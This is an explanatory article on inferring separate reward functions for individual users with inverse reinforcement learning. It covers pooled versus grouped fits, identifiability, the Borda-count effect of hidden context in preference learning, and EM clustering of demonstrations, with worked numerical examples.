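# Inferring a separate objective for each user: grouping people by reward and adapting to new ones from few demonstrations

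## What does it mean to infer an objective for each user?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from a record of what they did. IRL searches for a reward, a numerical score for behaviour, that would account for the recorded behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Choi and Kim's *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* lists uses that include inferring taxi drivers' route preferences from GPS records and patients' preferences about when to have a liver transplant.

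Most IRL methods assume that a single reward explains all the data. But the data often come from many people, who may weigh the same things differently. Personalized methods instead try to infer a separate objective for each person, usually from very little data per person.

*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates three passengers in a self-driving car on a three-lane highway. Alice cares only about speed. Bob likes speed too, but dislikes hard acceleration and motion sickness. Zoey likes speed until her sickness crosses a threshold, and then her mood collapses. The car's planner penalizes the same three things for everyone (slowness, acceleration and sickness), and only the weights differ. After 256 simulated trips each, with medium susceptibility to sickness, Alice's weights were 0.98 on speed and almost nothing on the other two, while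 Bob's were 0.20 on speed, 0.65 on sickness and 0.15 on acceleration. These weights came from comparisons between pairs of trips rather than from watching anyone drive, but either way the task is to infer each person's objective.

### The reward and the data

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. A state s describes the situation, including details such as the car's lane and speed and the position of other cars. An action a is something the person can do next. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each action. A demonstration, or trajectory, is a recorded sequence of states and the actions someone took in them.

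Features, written φ(s,a), are the measured aspects of behaviour that the reward scores. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses speed for efficiency, acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) for comfort, and a risk term based on the time gap to the car in front. The reward of user u is then a weighted sum:

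R_u(s,a) = w_u · φ(s,a)

All users share φ, so it has no subscript, but the reward weights w_u differ from person to person. Leaving discounting aside, the total reward of a trip is w_u times the trip's feature totals. Suppose a fast trip saves ten minutes and involves four hard brakings, while a smooth trip saves no time and involves none. A hurried passenger who counts +1 per minute saved and −1 per braking values the fast trip at 10 − 4 = 6 and the smooth one at 0. A careful passenger who also counts +1 per minute saved but −4 per braking values the fast trip at 10 − 16 = −6, and so prefers the smooth one.

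Sharing φ is a substantive assumption. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) make it explicit for human values. They assume that people nearly agree on what each value means in a given domain but may differ in how much importance they give it. If two passengers mean different things by "comfort", no choice of weights can capture that difference.

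Linearity is also an assumption, and it doesn't hold for Zoey. In a weighted sum, a little more speed can always make up for a little more sickness, but this isn't true for Zoey once her sickness passes a threshold. When her susceptibility was high, using the learned weights pushed her past that threshold in one of four test trips, and her average mood score fell from 0.746 to −33.25.

### From behaviour to weights

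People don't reliably pick the best option, so IRL needs a model of imperfect choice. The most common one works action by action. Let Q(s,a) be the immediate reward of an action plus the discounted value of what follows, computed with some candidate weights w. The person then picks action a with probability

P(a | s, w) = exp(β Q(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s,b))

where the sum runs over all available actions b, and β is the rationality parameter. If one of two actions is better by one unit, someone with β = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time and someone with β = 5 picks it 99% of the time. Multiplying these probabilities over every recorded action gives the likelihood of the demonstrations, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is the w that makes it largest.

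Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, find the reward weights by gradient ascent. They guess weights, solve for Q, compute the log-likelihood, adjust the weights to increase it, and repeat. In their smallest example, someone crosses a five-by-five grid to a goal by one of many shortest paths, which happens to miss the puddles. The fitted weights put the goal highest and puddles below bare ground, because a dislike of puddles makes this path more probable than indifference would. Maximum likelihood gives this result even though a single path is weak evidence that the person dislikes puddles.

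The alternative is to score whole trajectories. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) defines one probability distribution over complete sequences of decisions. A trajectory τ with feature totals f(τ) has probability proportional to exp(w · f(τ)), where β is absorbed into w. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the feature totals in the demonstrations minus the totals expected under the model. If the real driver brakes hard less often than expected under the model, the weight on hard braking goes down, and fitting stops when the totals agree.

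*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) shows that the two likelihoods are sometimes the same. If the value of a state is a soft maximum, V(s) = (1/β) log Σ_b exp(β Q(s,b)), then each action has probability exp(β(Q − V)). With no discounting and predictable transitions, Q is the immediate reward plus the V of the next state. When the probabilities along a path are multiplied, every intermediate V appears in the exponent once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel. This leaves exp(β × total reward), divided by a constant that depends only on the start. The argument also requires a destination that the traveller is sure to reach and no loops worth repeating forever. It does not hold as it stands with discounting or random transitions.

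Models that make an action's probability proportional to exp(βQ) can still differ in how they compute Q. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues average over noisy future actions, while Choi and Kim assume future actions are optimal. The choice of likelihood can matter in practice. On a 16-by-16 grid with demonstrations cut to 60 steps, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' action-level method did best of seven once it had 30 trajectories, and the maximum-entropy method lagged behind, which they attribute to the short trajectories.

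### Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

A reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterized all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal, and there are infinitely many. A model of noisy choice rules out the zero reward, under which people would act at random, but many other rewards still fit the same behaviour.

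Part of the ambiguity is in the scale of the reward. Doubling the weights w and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged, so behaviour can't separate strong preferences from reliable choosing. Researchers usually fix the scale by convention. Mo and colleagues, for example, require the weights to be positive and sum to one.

Another part is known as shaping, which adds to the reward the discounted value of Φ at the next state minus its value at the current state, where Φ can be any function of the state. Over a trajectory these additions cancel except at the ends, and choices don't change. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this is the only freedom left once the transitions and the discounting are fixed. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the qualification that the reward is also undetermined wherever the demonstrator never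 goes, which matters a lot for individuals.

Restricting the reward to a few features helps, since a shaping term survives only if the features can express it. The weights may still not be uniquely determined. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recalls Abbeel and Ng's result that matching a demonstrator's feature totals is enough to imitate them but doesn't determine the weights. Correlated features are a common cause. When Bob is highly susceptible to sickness, his learned weight on sickness is only 0.03, although the simulated Bob minds sickness a great deal, and his weight on acceleration is 0.42. Hard acceleration brings on sickness, so a weight on one can stand in for a weight on the other. Mo and colleagues warn against reading the learned weights as Bob's own coefficients.

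Even unlimited data would not remove the ambiguity from shaping and scale, and having only a few demonstrations adds more. For example, we may know that the passenger from earlier counts +1 per minute saved, but not the penalty per braking. If the passenger takes the fast trip, which saves ten minutes with four brakings, we learn only that the penalty is below 2.5. If the passenger turns down another trip that saves ten minutes with eight brakings, we learn that it is above 1.25. Even if the passenger never errs, these two choices leave every value in between possible. And if a user's recorded trips were all on empty roads, we can't infer anything from them about the user's penalty for collisions.

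### One reward, one each, or something in between

A pooled fit estimates one set of d weights, one per feature, for all N users. It assumes that everyone shares these weights and treats differences between people as noise. This makes the most of scarce data, but if the assumption is wrong, the result can be a compromise that suits nobody.

Fitting each user separately means estimating N × d numbers without assuming that users resemble one another. This can work when each person supplies plenty of data. *A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style* (2022) describes work by Kuderer and colleagues, who fitted individual rewards to real highway driving and reproduced distinct levels of acceleration and jerk, though for only two users. Choi and Kim object that the data from any one person may be far too sparse for separate fits.

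Partial sharing uses data from other users to help estimate each user's weights, without forcing everyone's weights to be equal. One method sorts the demonstrations into K groups and fits one set of weights per group. Another gives each user (or each trajectory) its own weights but starts from a common population prior, a distribution over weights learned from the whole data set. Both assume that people's weights follow some pattern. They fail when a user resembles nobody else or is put in the wrong group, because other people's data then pull the estimate away from that user's true weights.

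Babeş-Vroman and colleagues compared all three approaches on a simulated highway with features for speed, collisions and driving off the road. A human subject acted out four driving styles. "Safe" avoided collisions and stayed on the road, "Student" avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road, and the other two hit every car they could. The learner then saw a new stretch of driving by Student and had to act well according to Student's reward. Grouping the earlier demonstrations first made much better use of the data than learning from the new drive alone, and also beat fitting one reward to all the demonstrations. The test favoured grouping because one person performed four sharply different roles and the new driver was sure to belong to one of them.

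### Whose demonstration, and which intention?

Papers on this subject use two kinds of data, often without distinguishing them. In data labelled by user, each demonstration is tagged with the person who gave it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use this kind, with a separate set of comparisons for each agent and a rule that assigns whole agents to groups. In unlabelled data, the demonstrations are pooled without a record of who gave them. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) aims to recover both the number of behavioural modes and a reward for each from unlabelled trajectories. A review, *Towards Sample-Efficiency and Generalization of Transfer and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), suggests that multi-task and multi-agent IRL could also count as multi-intention IRL, since all three recover several rewards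 from distinct sources.

Labelling trips by driver makes it easier to infer each driver's weights. Suppose a typical trip by a careful driver is twice as likely under careful weights as under hurried ones. Starting from even odds, one unlabelled trip makes careful weights 67% probable. Five such trips from one driver, whose weights are known to stay the same throughout, raise the odds to 32 to 1, or 97%.

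Using a single weight vector w_u for each user assumes that the user's weights stay the same throughout. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues give the example of a driver who wants to get to the store safely one day and is rushing to a meeting on another. In this literature, an intention is one of the reward functions that produced the data. One person may have several intentions, and two people may share one. Like pooling data across people, fitting a single w_u to everything the driver did risks a compromise that describes neither day. Choi and Kim allow the reward to change between trajectories but not within one. Mo and colleagues hold a passenger's preference fixed for a whole experiment and say that changing preferences would need a different model. It is even harder to tell a change of intention from a mistake or a response to heavier traffic.

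### How to score the result

The natural measure of an inferred reward is how much the user loses when a system acts on it. Choi and Kim use the expected value difference (EVD), which is the value of the best policy for the user's true reward minus the value of the best policy for the learned reward, with both values computed under the true reward.

Suppose the hurried passenger's true weights are +1 per minute and −1 per braking, so that the fast trip is worth 6 and the smooth trip 0. If the system learns −2 per braking, it values the fast trip at 10 − 8 = 2 and still chooses it, so the EVD is zero even though the weight is off by a factor of two. If it learns −3, it values the fast trip at −2 and chooses the smooth one, so the EVD is 6. Errors that don't change the plan therefore don't affect EVD, which is mostly what one wants, but they can still lead to a wrong choice later between a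 different pair of trips. EVD is also measured in units of the user's own reward, so multiplying the true weights by ten would raise the loss from 6 to 60. Computing it requires the true reward, which is unknown for real people.

When a method groups demonstrations, researchers also check whether the groups are correct. Choi and Kim report an F-score and the normalized mutual information (NMI) without giving formulas. A common F-score for groupings is based on pairs of demonstrations. Precision is the share of pairs the method grouped together that are in the same true group, recall is the share of pairs in the same true group that the method grouped together, and F is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). NMI measures how much knowing a demonstration's assigned group reduces uncertainty about its true group, divided (in one common version) by the average entropy of the two groupings. It is 0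 when the assigned groups give no information about the true ones and 1 when the two groupings are identical except for the group names.

Take four demonstrations, a and b careful, c and d hurried:

| Assigned groups | F-score | NMI |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b}, {c, d} | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| {a, b, c}, {d} | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| {a, b, c, d} | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| {a}, {b}, {c}, {d} | 0.00 | 0.67 |

The F-score only lightly penalizes lumping everyone together, and NMI only lightly penalizes not grouping at all, so it's worth using both. On a simulated robot arm, Mone and colleagues' method split six true modes into twelve groups because it separated movements with the elbow up from those with the elbow down. They report an NMI of 0.84, which is the score for six equal groups each cut exactly in half. Whether the split is a mistake depends on whether any user cares about the elbow's position.

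Grouping trajectories well doesn't guarantee accurate rewards, either. In Choi and Kim's simulated-highway test, an earlier grouping method that was allowed up to six groups scored 0.96 on both measures. Its average EVD was 0.89, with a standard error of 0.57, compared with 0.52 for fitting every trajectory separately.

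## What goes wrong when different users are fitted as one?

A pooled fit treats everyone's data as if one person had produced it. With the maximum-entropy model, we can work out exactly what this does. As with a single demonstrator, fitting stops when the feature totals we expect under the model agree with those in the data. If many users make m trips in total, all choosing from the same set of routes, this means

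E_w[f] = (1/m) Σ_i f(τ_i)

where the left side is the expected totals under the fitted weights w, and f(τ_i) stands for the totals of trip i. So a pooled fit matches the average of the users' feature totals, with each user counting in proportion to the number of trips they contributed.

The average feature scores are the only part of the data that affects the fitted weights. If half the trips score (10, 0) on speed and comfort and the other half score (0, 10), the average is (5, 5), and the weights are the same as if everyone had taken a (5, 5) route from the same set of available routes. More data only makes the estimate of the average more precise. A better optimizer doesn't help either, because with predictable transitions the log-likelihood has no local maxima below the global one.

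Ziebart and colleagues present this matching as a guarantee, since a learner that matches a demonstrator's totals earns the same reward as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are. When many users give demonstrations, the learner matches the totals averaged over all their trips, so each user is guaranteed only what that average is worth under their own weights.

### Three routes and two users

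Suppose routes A, B and C score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on speed and comfort. Half the users are hurried, with weights (0.9, 0.1), and half are careful, with weights (0.1, 0.9). A route's value to a user is the weighted sum of its scores, and each user picks a route with probability proportional to exp(value). For a hurried user, A is worth 9, C is worth 4 and B is worth 1. For a careful user, the values of A and B are swapped.

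| Route | Hurried users | Careful users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 0) | 99.3% | 0.03% | 49.7% |
| B (0, 10) | 0.03% | 99.3% | 49.7% |
| C (4, 4) | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

A single reward with weights of about (2.15, 2.15) fits the last column exactly. It gives A and B a score of 21.5 each and C a score of 17.2, which makes C about 74 times less likely than A, as in the data. The fit is perfect by the usual standards, even though no user has weights close to these.

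Now suppose route B closes. The pooled reward predicts that people will take A 98.7% of the time. In fact, hurried users take A 99.3% of the time and careful users take it 4.7% of the time, so the true overall share is 52.0%. C was the second choice of both kinds of user, but hardly anyone took it while their favourite was available, so the pooled fit gives C a low reward. A model of this form also keeps the odds between A and C fixed whatever other routes are open, a property economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This property holds for each user's choices but not for those of a mixed population.

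A hurried user gets 8.96 on average when choosing for themselves, but only 4.99 from a system that imitates the pooled choices. This is a simple case of negative transfer, where using other people's data gives a worse result than ignoring it.

Even if the system finds each user's true weights, averaging them can give both users a worse route than necessary. If C were (6, 6), the average weights of (0.5, 0.5) would score A and B at 5 and C at 6, so the system would send everyone along C. Each user would get 6, when their preferred route would give them 9. C is a sensible compromise, but users making separate trips don't need to compromise.

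Fitting a single reward to the pooled choices can make people appear to dislike both speed and comfort. With C at (6, 6), people choose it 4.7% of the time and split the rest evenly between A and B. The only weights that reproduce these shares are about −1.15 on speed and −1.15 on comfort. They are negative because few people choose C, which has the highest total of the two features. A system planning with this reward would choose a (0, 0) route over a (10, 10) route, although both kinds of user would value the first at 0 and the second at 10. If the weights had to be at least zero, the fit would set both to zero, as if users cared about neither feature.

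### Why a good fit can hide this

In the first version of the example, the pooled model's predictions were exactly right until the menu changed. Testing it on held-out trips from the same three routes would not have revealed the problem, because those trips contain the same mixture of users. So a good pooled fit doesn't show that users agree. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, make the general point that two rewards can produce identical behaviour in the environment where a system learned them and different behaviour in one with new options.

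This matters for how we read real results. Ziebart and colleagues fitted what they called a "collective utility function" to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On 7,403 test trips, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that simply picked the fastest route. But they split the data by trip and not by driver, and they report only averages over all the trips. The result is good evidence that one reward can predict a fleet's routes fairly well. It doesn't tell us whether the 25 drivers had the same priorities. (Taxi drivers may be a favourable case for pooling, since they do the same job for similar pay.)

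If the data are labeled by user, an easy check is to compare each user's feature totals with those the pooled model predicts. In the first version of the example, hurried users average about (9.96, 0.03), while the model predicts (4.99, 4.99) for everyone.

Disagreement between users can also look like noise. Suppose the data had come only from days when B was closed, so that 52% of trips used A and 48% used C. A single reward fits this with a gap of about 0.08 between the scores of A and C, as if everyone were choosing almost at random. The true gaps are 5 in favour of A for hurried users and 3 in favour of C for careful ones. With all three routes open, the error goes the other way. If we rescale the pooled weights of (2.15, 2.15) to sum to one, as each user's true weights do, the rationality parameter β comes out at 4.3, when every user's true β is 1. So the pooled fit can make people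 look much less or much more reliable than they are, depending on which options they had.

A minority can lose all influence on the plan even though its weights are included in the average. If C stays at (6, 6) and p is the share of hurried users, then under the averaged true weights A scores 1 + 8p and C scores 6, so A wins whenever p is above 62.5%. Careful users could make up 37% of the population and still get route A, which is worth 1 to them, instead of B, which is worth 9.

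Switching to a Bayesian method doesn't solve the problem if the method still assumes one reward. The usual rule multiplies the likelihoods of all the evidence. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that when two sources conflict, every candidate reward has a low likelihood under at least one of them, and normalizing the result is likely to produce garbage. In their example, one person says she wants the shortest flight but has usually bought the cheapest. The four flights are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. Her statement suggests weights of (−1, −9) on dollars and hours, and her past purchases suggest (−9, −1). Under the average of the two, the $2 flight is best, but its reward under the first set of weights is −47, compared with −18 for the best flight. Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend keeping some probability on rewards that favor each of the four flights,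 and asking her before booking. That is a good approach when one person's wishes are unclear, but if two people want different flights, asking them won't reveal one reward that suits both.

Similar problems arise when people share a goal but differ in skill. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) argue in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* that standard imitation methods treat mixed data as homogeneous and so learn the faults of the weaker demonstrators.

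### The same problem with comparisons

Much preference data consists of comparisons and not demonstrations. Developers of chatbots, for example, show people pairs of responses, fit a reward model (a network that scores responses) to their choices, and then train the chatbot to score well. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The standard model of a choice between a and b, known as Bradley-Terry, is the same exponential rule as before with only two options:

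P(a preferred to b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

The fitted score u(a) depends on the response but not on who is judging it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects the judgement but is missing from the model's input "hidden context". The annotator's identity is one case, and others include the instructions the annotator was following and the day of the week. They prove that, with hidden context, standard preference learning ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option beats a randomly drawn option:

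BC(a) = (1/|A|) Σ_b p(a, b)

Here A is the set of options and p(a, b) is the share of comparisons between a and b that a wins, with p(a, a) set to 1/2. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points according to their place on each ballot. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give each option any score.

The reason is close to the feature-matching argument. If we set the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero and ignore a small regularization term, each option's predicted win rates must add up to the same total as its observed win rates. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the options with more observed wins must get the higher scores. The fit matches average wins, just as pooled IRL matches average features, and in both cases averaging discards the information about who chose what.

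Fitting different users as one can put the wrong option first, against the majority's preference, even when most people prefer the option with the higher average value in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options. Option a is worth 10 to 60% of annotators and 0 to the rest. Option b is worth 3 to 90% of annotators and 1 to the rest. Option c is worth 2 to everyone. The average values are 6, 2.8 and 2. Most annotators agree with this order in every pair, since 60% prefer a to b, 60% prefer a to c, and 90% prefer b to c. Yet the Borda counts are 0.57 for a, 0.60 for b and 0.33 for c, so standard preference learning puts b first. If we solve for the fitted scores, the model predicts that b beats a about 54% of the time, but only 40% of annotators prefer b to a.

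Option b wins only because it beats c by a wide margin. Without c, the Borda counts of a and b would be 0.55 and 0.45, and a would come first. So the winner can depend on which poor options the developers happened to include in the comparisons.

The Borda count also ignores how strongly people prefer one option to another, since it is equivalent to averaging an option's percentile in each annotator's own ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users are well off and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, while the poorer minority needs the information badly. Mentioning the grants has the higher average value, but the fitted reward favours leaving them out. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't conclude that average value is always the better rule, since it can let the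 people with the most extreme preferences decide the outcome. Another known weakness of the Borda count is that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences, for example by ranking their favourite option's closest rival last.

No algorithm can always recover the average values from anonymous comparisons, as Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove. In the example of the three routes, suppose both kinds of user compare routes without making mistakes. Hurried users rank A over C over B, and careful users rank B over C over A, so every pair splits evenly. The splits are the same whether C is (4, 4), which makes it the worst route on average, or (6, 6), which makes it the best, so a method that uses only these comparisons can't get both cases right.

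Sometimes the hidden context is harmless. The fit still ranks options by average value if each annotator's departure from that average is random, independent across options and equally spread for every option (the distribution of departures must also meet a mild condition, which normal and uniform noise both satisfy). These assumptions describe careless judging fairly well, but not people with different reward weights. A user who cares more than average about speed values every fast route above the average, and the fastest ones by the largest margin, so the departures are neither independent nor equally spread.

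The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is distributional preference learning. The model outputs a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. In one version this is a normal distribution with mean μ(a) and standard deviation σ(a), and the probability that a beats b becomes

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version spreads probability over ten fixed score levels. A wide distribution is a warning that people may disagree about that response. It is not meant to reflect a shortage of data, and it need not narrow as more comparisons come in.

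They tested the method by fine-tuning Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on comparisons that annotators had judged for either helpfulness or harmlessness, without labels showing which. They then tested it on jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. Using the ten-level model alone raised this to 32.1%. But when the researchers scored each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution, so that disputed responses scored badly, the rate fell to 13.4%. Accuracy at judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. In the original data the prompt usually showed which standard applied, so the researchers had strengthened the effect they were looking for by having GPT-3.5 relabel half the comparisons by the opposite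 standard.

Avoiding whatever people disagree about makes sense for a guardrail, but much less sense for personal tastes. If the model had the correct spread of values for the three routes, scoring by the bottom of the distribution would choose C every time, even at (4, 4), because nobody hates it. The model also might not find the spread. When every pair splits evenly, equal means fit the data perfectly whatever the standard deviations are, so the comparisons contain no sign of the disagreement. Distributional preference learning can often show a developer that something is missing from the data, but not which user wants what.

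### When averaging is reasonable

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, 2020) makes the best theoretical case for pooling. It assumes that users share a common set of weights w*, and that user i acts optimally for weights w_i = w* + η_i, where η_i is random noise drawn independently for each user. The goal is a policy that does well under w*, so the paper treats differences between people as errors that the system should disregard.

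Their argument compares the learned policy with a "uniform mixture", which picks one user at random and does what that user would do. Any algorithm that matches average feature totals, including maximum-entropy IRL, earns nearly the same reward as this mixture. This part follows from linearity and holds however much the users differ. The number of users it calls for can be large. With d features of size at most 1, an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ takes

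n ≥ 72 d ln(2/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

users. For three features, a discount factor γ of 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 80,000 people. It's a worst-case figure, and 50 simulated users were plenty in their experiments.

The paper uses the like-mindedness assumption to assess how good the mixture is. It proves that if the noise is independent across features and its square isn't too heavy-tailed, the mixture's expected reward under w* falls short of the best possible by an amount that depends on the size of the noise. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the shortfall is of order dσ.

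To prove this, let μ* be the expected feature totals of the best policy for w*, and μ_i those of user i's policy. The loss from following user i is w* · (μ* − μ_i), which equals (w_i − η_i) · (μ* − μ_i). Since user i's policy is the best one for w_i, the term w_i · (μ* − μ_i) can't be positive. The loss is therefore at most η_i · (μ_i − μ*), which is no more than the length of η_i times the length of μ_i − μ*. The noise η_i has a typical length of σ√d, and with features of size at most 1, the length of μ_i − μ* is at most 2√d/(1 − γ). The loss is therefore at most 2dσ/(1 − γ) on average.

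Their simulations are consistent with this. In a sailing task on a 10-by-10 grid, where no true weight was larger than 1, the mixture's reward was 14.27 at σ = 0.5 and 9.84 at σ = 1. The feature-matching algorithm's reward was nearly the same throughout.

Adding more users doesn't close the gap, because the mixture still includes everyone's errors. Noothigattu and colleagues show that no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the mixture in the worst case. They construct a problem with three actions and three possible settings of w*, each of which makes a different action best. Exactly a third of the users choose each action under all three settings, so even infinite data isn't enough to identify the true setting.

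Outside such cases, it's sometimes possible to do better than the average. In one of their tests, each user makes a single choice among options with features (1, 1), (2, −δ) and (−δ, 2), where δ is now positive, and the common weights are (1, 1). The first option is always best under the common weights, but when δ is small few users choose it, because a little noise in either direction makes one of the others look better. As in the three-route example with C at (6, 6), a good compromise is rarely anyone's first choice, so taking the most popular option fails. Noothigattu and colleagues instead search for the w* that would produce the observed shares once Gaussian noise is added. With 500 simulated users, this found the best option every time unless δ was very close to zero. The method works because it models how the users' weights vary, which a pooled fit doesn't do.

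The theorem is little help with the hurried and careful users. We can write their weights as (0.5, 0.5) plus or minus (0.4, −0.4), but these deviations aren't independent noise, since a user who cares more about speed always cares less about comfort. Their size is a bigger problem. If we divide the routes' features by ten so that none exceeds 1, the bound allows a loss of 1.6 on a single choice. The best route under the average weights is worth only 0.6, so the bound rules nothing out. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that if people have "wildly divergent" rewards, the combined policy may not behave coherently.

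Even where the bound is tight, it measures reward under w*, not under each user's own weights. That is the right measure if w* reflects what everyone really wants. One suggested example is morality, based on John Rawls's idea that people share a moral grammar and apply it imperfectly. But it's hard to see a careful passenger's wish for comfort as a failed attempt to want the average amount.

But the same algebra shows when merging does little harm to individuals. If a system follows the best policy for w*, the loss to user i under that user's own weights is again at most η_i · (μ_i − μ*). People whose weights are close to the average therefore lose little, and may lose nothing, from sharing a plan. With C at (6, 6), everyone whose weights sum to one and who puts more than 0.6 on speed prefers route A, so users at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 can share one reward without any loss.

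### One decision for everyone

So far each user could have had their own route. When users have to share one, as passengers in the same car do, their rewards have to be combined somehow. The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic argument for a weighted sum in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences over gambles, and the group's, obey the axioms of expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone in it is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant.

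The last condition means that the group's utility can depend only on the individual utilities. Each person's utility for a coin toss between two gambles is halfway between their utilities for the two, and the group's utility must be halfway too. A function that behaves this way for every mixture has to be linear. If the group also prefers whatever everyone prefers, none of the weights on individual utilities needs to be negative.

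With linear rewards this has a convenient consequence. Writing a_u for the weight of user u in the sum,

Σ_u a_u (w_u · f) = (Σ_u a_u w_u) · f

so the group's reward is an ordinary reward whose weights are a weighted sum of the users' weights. For two passengers who count equally in one car, C at (6, 6) gives a total of 12, while A and B give 10 each. Averaging the true weights picks C, and by Harsanyi's standard that is correct.

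For separate trips the comparison is different. Giving each user their own best route is always at least as good as giving everyone the same one:

Σ_u max_r R_u(r) ≥ max_r Σ_u R_u(r)

Here the left side is 9 + 9 = 18 and the right side is 12. The two are equal only when a single route is best for everyone. Harsanyi's argument therefore doesn't support averaging when people can be served separately, because giving A to one user and B to the other scores higher on his own weighted sum.

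The theorem doesn't specify how much each person should count, and IRL can't settle this. Behaviour doesn't determine the scale of a person's reward separately from their β, so whose wishes count for more depends on a convention, such as making the weights sum to one. If we tripled the careful user's weights to (0.3, 2.7), that user would still rank the routes the same way, but the best shared route would switch from C to B. Some people also reject the assumption that the group should follow expected utility. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a group might reasonably prefer a coin toss between A and B to A for certain, because the toss gives both people a chance. If only A and B are available, a weighted sum that counts both users equally gives the toss the same value as A for certain.

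Even someone who accepts Harsanyi's sum shouldn't use a pooled fit to find it. With C at (6, 6), the sum ranks C first, while the reward fitted to everyone's pooled choices has weights of −1.15 and ranks C last. To compute the sum, we have to infer each user's reward separately and then add them, so even a system that makes only one decision for everyone needs an estimate of each person's reward.

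## How are demonstrations grouped by the reward behind them?

Grouping makes up for scarce data about each person by pooling demonstrations from people with the same priorities. At the start, we know neither the rewards nor which demonstrations served the same one. If we knew the groups, we could fit a reward to each with ordinary IRL, and if we knew the rewards, we could work out which one each demonstration probably served.

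Expectation maximization (EM) is a standard procedure for circular problems like this. It starts with guessed rewards, uses them to estimate the groups, refits the rewards to those groups, and repeats. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues applied it to IRL in 2011, and much later work builds on their version. They assume that there are at most K intentions, with K chosen in advance, and that each demonstration serves one intention from start to finish. The demonstrations are not labeled by intention. Intention j has reward weights θ_j and a share ρ_j, the fraction of demonstrations that serve it.

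The E step computes the probability z_ij that demonstration i belongs to group j, given the current weights and shares:

z_ij = ρ_j Π_(s,a) π_θj(a|s) / Z_i

Here π_θj(a|s) is the probability that someone with weights θ_j takes action a in state s, the product runs over every step of the demonstration, and Z_i makes the probabilities for demonstration i sum to one. The chance that an action leads to a given next state cancels because it doesn't depend on what the person wants.

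The M step then updates the shares and the weights:

ρ_j = (1/N) Σ_i z_ij

θ_j = the θ that maximizes Σ_i z_ij log P(τ_i | θ)

The new share is the average membership probability over all N demonstrations. The new weights solve the usual maximum-likelihood IRL problem, but with the log-likelihood of each demonstration i multiplied by z_ij.

A round of EM never makes the data less likely. The log-likelihood of demonstration i is the log of a sum over groups, which is awkward to maximize directly. But for any membership probabilities that sum to one,

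log Σ_j ρ_j P(τ_i | θ_j) ≥ Σ_j z_ij log(ρ_j P(τ_i | θ_j) / z_ij)

because the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. The two sides are equal when z_ij comes from the E step. The M step raises the right side as far as it will go, and the left side has to rise at least as much.

### One round by hand

In the earlier example of three routes, A is at (10, 0), B at (0, 10) and C at (4, 4). Suppose EM has already reached the true weights, (0.9, 0.1) for hurried users and (0.1, 0.9) for careful ones, with equal shares. A hurried user takes A with probability 0.993 and a careful user with probability 0.00033. The E step therefore gives a demonstration consisting of a single trip along A a probability of 0.993/(0.993 + 0.00033) = 0.9997 of belonging to the hurried group. Both kinds of user take C with probability 0.0067, so a single trip along C has a probability of exactly 0.5 of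 belonging to either group.

In the M step, the hurried group receives nearly all the A trips, a tiny fraction of the B trips and half the C trips, so its trips are 99.3% A, 0.03% B and 0.7% C. Hurried users really choose in these proportions, so refitting returns (0.9, 0.1) and EM stops.

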